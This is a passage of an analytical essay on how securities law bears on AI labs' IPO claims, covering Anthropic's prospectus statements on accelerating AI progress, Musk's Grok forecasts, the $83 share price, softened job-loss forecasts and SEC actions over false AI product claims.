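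This is one of the strongest continuation claims any lab has made. It is reading (c), progress from all sources combined, plus the claim that the pace is doubling. Anthropic's public position in June had been conditional. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, reported that the company wanted labs to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began to build their successors. So Anthropic went further on this subject in its prospectus than it had in public.

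Legal caution may explain the first change. A US appeals court ruled against Facebook in 2023 for describing misuse of its users' data as something that might happen when it had already happened, and the Supreme Court later left that ruling in place. A company that has failed to notice an acceleration shouldn't tell investors only that it "may" fail to notice one. Anthropic hasn't said why it changed the wording, but a careful lawyer would have asked for the new version.

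The change on 10 November is harder to judge because, by Anthropic's account, it rests on what the company expects from future models. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify which models these are, how much acceleration they should bring, or when. METR has seen some of the forecasts, but Anthropic's redactions prevented it from describing them. Under *Omnicare*, Anthropic could be liable if it didn't believe its own determination or made it misleading by leaving out facts, but an outsider can't easily check either.

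Earlier evidence suggests the company was already close to the threshold. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that progress had accelerated by "less than a factor of 2". METR, which reviewed the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Anthropic's statement was true, but METR thought the public report understated the acceleration. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

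IT之家 mentions the objection that a prospectus is a sales document as well as a disclosure. A risk factor is also a fairly safe place for a boast. If Anthropic writes that its AI may improve dangerously fast and this doesn't happen, few investors will sue over it. But Anthropic did very little to publicise the new determination, and Zinner found no separate announcement of it in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A company that wanted to use the news to sell shares would have been foolish to leave it among 93 pages of risks. This is only modest evidence of sincerity, though, because Anthropic's lawyers may have said that a press release would break the limits on publicity.

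According to IT之家, Anthropic also said in the November amendment that it didn't intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human supervision, and that it was considering a policy change to keep people in control. The statement limits how far the company says it will take the self-improvement that Mowshowitz sees as its core business plan.

#### Hedges and benefits

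Anthropic described the benefits of AI more carefully than the acceleration. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes a passage in which the company says AI will "profoundly accelerate" progress in medicine, "potentially curing diseases" such as cancer and Alzheimer's. The company introduces this with "we believe", which makes it an opinion, and "potentially" qualifies the claim about cures, the part that a reader would remember.

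The wording is even more cautious when Anthropic describes something it has already done. The company says Claude has discovered a molecular machine that "might have the potential to be developed" into a biotechnology tool, "perhaps for gene editing". The discovery is a present fact that somebody could check, so the hedges apply only to its possible uses. Essays such as *Machines of Loving Grace* also contain many caveats, but Amodei included dates for his predictions in them.

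The State of AI identifies a risk in being too reassuring. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had warned publicly under his own name that AI could threaten human survival. If the company played down that danger in its prospectus, a senior employee would be on record contradicting it. Employees' statements about scaling could create the same problem. Sixteen days after Anthropic priced its shares, Jared Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had driven most of the recent progress. A court would judge the prospectus by the facts on the day it took effect, but the court could use a later essay as evidence of what the company knew.

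### Musk's forecasts after the SpaceX IPO

A false statement about xAI in SpaceX's June 2026 prospectus would expose SpaceX to the same strict liability. But xAI accounted for only a fifth of the combined value in February's merger. A buyer who sued over a claim about Grok would have to show that the claim mattered to someone investing in rockets, satellites and AI together.

Musk's later forecasts carry less legal risk. SpaceX was already listed when he said in November that Grok 5 could overtake Anthropic's models within months, so the safe harbour could protect him if the company had given adequate warnings, or if nobody could prove he knew the forecast was false. The safe harbour would not have covered the same forecast in the June prospectus.

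Musk's record at Tesla shows how much it matters whether a claim is about the future. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed a shareholder lawsuit over Tesla's self-driving technology, partly because some of the claims were about plans and goals. But when Musk tweeted in 2018 that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private, he was making a claim about the present. He and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle with the SEC, though a jury cleared him in 2023 when investors sued over the tweet.

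### What the $83 price shows

Buyers paid $83 a share on 18 November, valuing Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. Eight days earlier, by Marcus's account, the company had been aiming for up to $1.4 trillion. Technology shares had been falling that month, so the demand was impressive.

But the price doesn't show whether scaling will continue. Public buyers took only about 6% of the company, and they were the people most eager to own it. Sceptics could decline to buy, but they couldn't bet against the shares until trading began. The price therefore reflected optimists' views more than a poll of all investors would have.

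The buyers may not have been thinking about scaling at all, since Anthropic's fast revenue growth was reason enough to buy. Some probably hoped to resell quickly, and those who sold at the first day's close made 17%. The next day the shares fell 9%, which cut Anthropic's value by about $160 billion, even though the relationship between compute and prediction error can't have changed much overnight.

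As in the worked example of OpenAI's valuation, even buyers who thought about scaling could have invested without believing it was likely to continue, if they expected a large enough payoff. Strict liability also gives buyers some assurance about the facts in the prospectus, but nobody has to compensate them if an honest forecast turns out to be wrong.

### Did the leaders soften their forecasts about jobs?

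In May 2026, the press reported that Altman and Amodei had toned down their predictions of job losses as their companies prepared for IPOs. Both companies filed confidentially the following month. A year earlier, Amodei had said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. In the prospectus passage that Turner quotes, Anthropic gives no percentage or date and says only that AI may bring economic disruption "similar to what has happened with previous technologies but greater in magnitude."

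Securities law gives a weak motive for the change, though the timing looks suspicious. A forecast about the whole job market isn't a statement about Anthropic's business, so investors would find it hard to sue over one. They might like the original forecast, since a company that can do half of all entry-level office work has an enormous market. Voters, politicians and customers' employees have much more reason to dislike it. If a leader softened it for strategic reasons, the aim was more likely to avoid a political backlash, which could also hurt an IPO.

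The other explanation is that the evidence changed their minds. Amodei and Altman had spent another year watching companies adopt AI more slowly than several of the labs' forecasts implied. This didn't refute Amodei's forecast, which still had up to four years left, but someone who learned from it would expect fewer sudden layoffs, whether or not an IPO was coming.

Anthropic's other claims didn't become milder, though they should have if lawyers had been toning down everything before the filing. In *When AI Builds Itself*, the company announced that Claude was writing more than 80% of its merged code, and that a typical engineer shipped about eight times as much each day as in 2024. In September Amodei wrote that AI was advancing "drastically faster". The leaders became more cautious about jobs but bolder about capabilities, which fits both a political motive and an honest change of mind.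 If they returned to their old forecasts once the shares were sold, that would point towards the political motive, but it is too early to tell because Anthropic has been listed for less than three weeks and OpenAI doesn't plan to list until 2027.

### What regulators have punished

In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the SEC was examining Altman's internal communications to see whether OpenAI's investors had been misled. The inquiry followed his brief dismissal in November 2023, when the board said he hadn't been consistently candid with it. In March 2024 OpenAI said a law firm's review had found that concerns about its statements to investors didn't cause the dismissal. OpenAI's board had commissioned that review, so it isn't fully independent. The SEC hasn't announced any charges, and the reported inquiry was about candour in general, not scaling.

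Regulators have acted against several smaller companies for false claims about AI.

| Company | Claim | What regulators alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser | It used clients' data and AI to choose investments | It didn't have the abilities it described | Settled in March 2024 for $225,000 |
| Global Predictions, an investment adviser | It was the first regulated AI financial adviser | It couldn't support the claim | Settled in March 2024 for $175,000 |
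| Presto Automation, a listed restaurant technology company | Its AI took drive-through orders without staff | Most orders needed human help | Settled in January 2025 with no fine |
| Nate, a private shopping app | Its AI completed purchases automatically | Workers overseas completed them by hand | Founder charged in April 2025 |

The case against Nate's founder matters most for private labs. He had raised more than $42 million from investors, and he faced criminal charges and a civil suit from the SEC even though the company had never been listed on a stock exchange.

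All four cases concern claims about what a product could do at the time. None of these companies got into trouble for predicting how good AI would become, which is what lab leaders do when they say that scaling continues. The most similar claim from a lab is Anthropic's statement in its prospectus that Claude wrote over 90% of its code in September. Investors could check that claim against the company's records and wouldn't have to argue about what Amodei believed.
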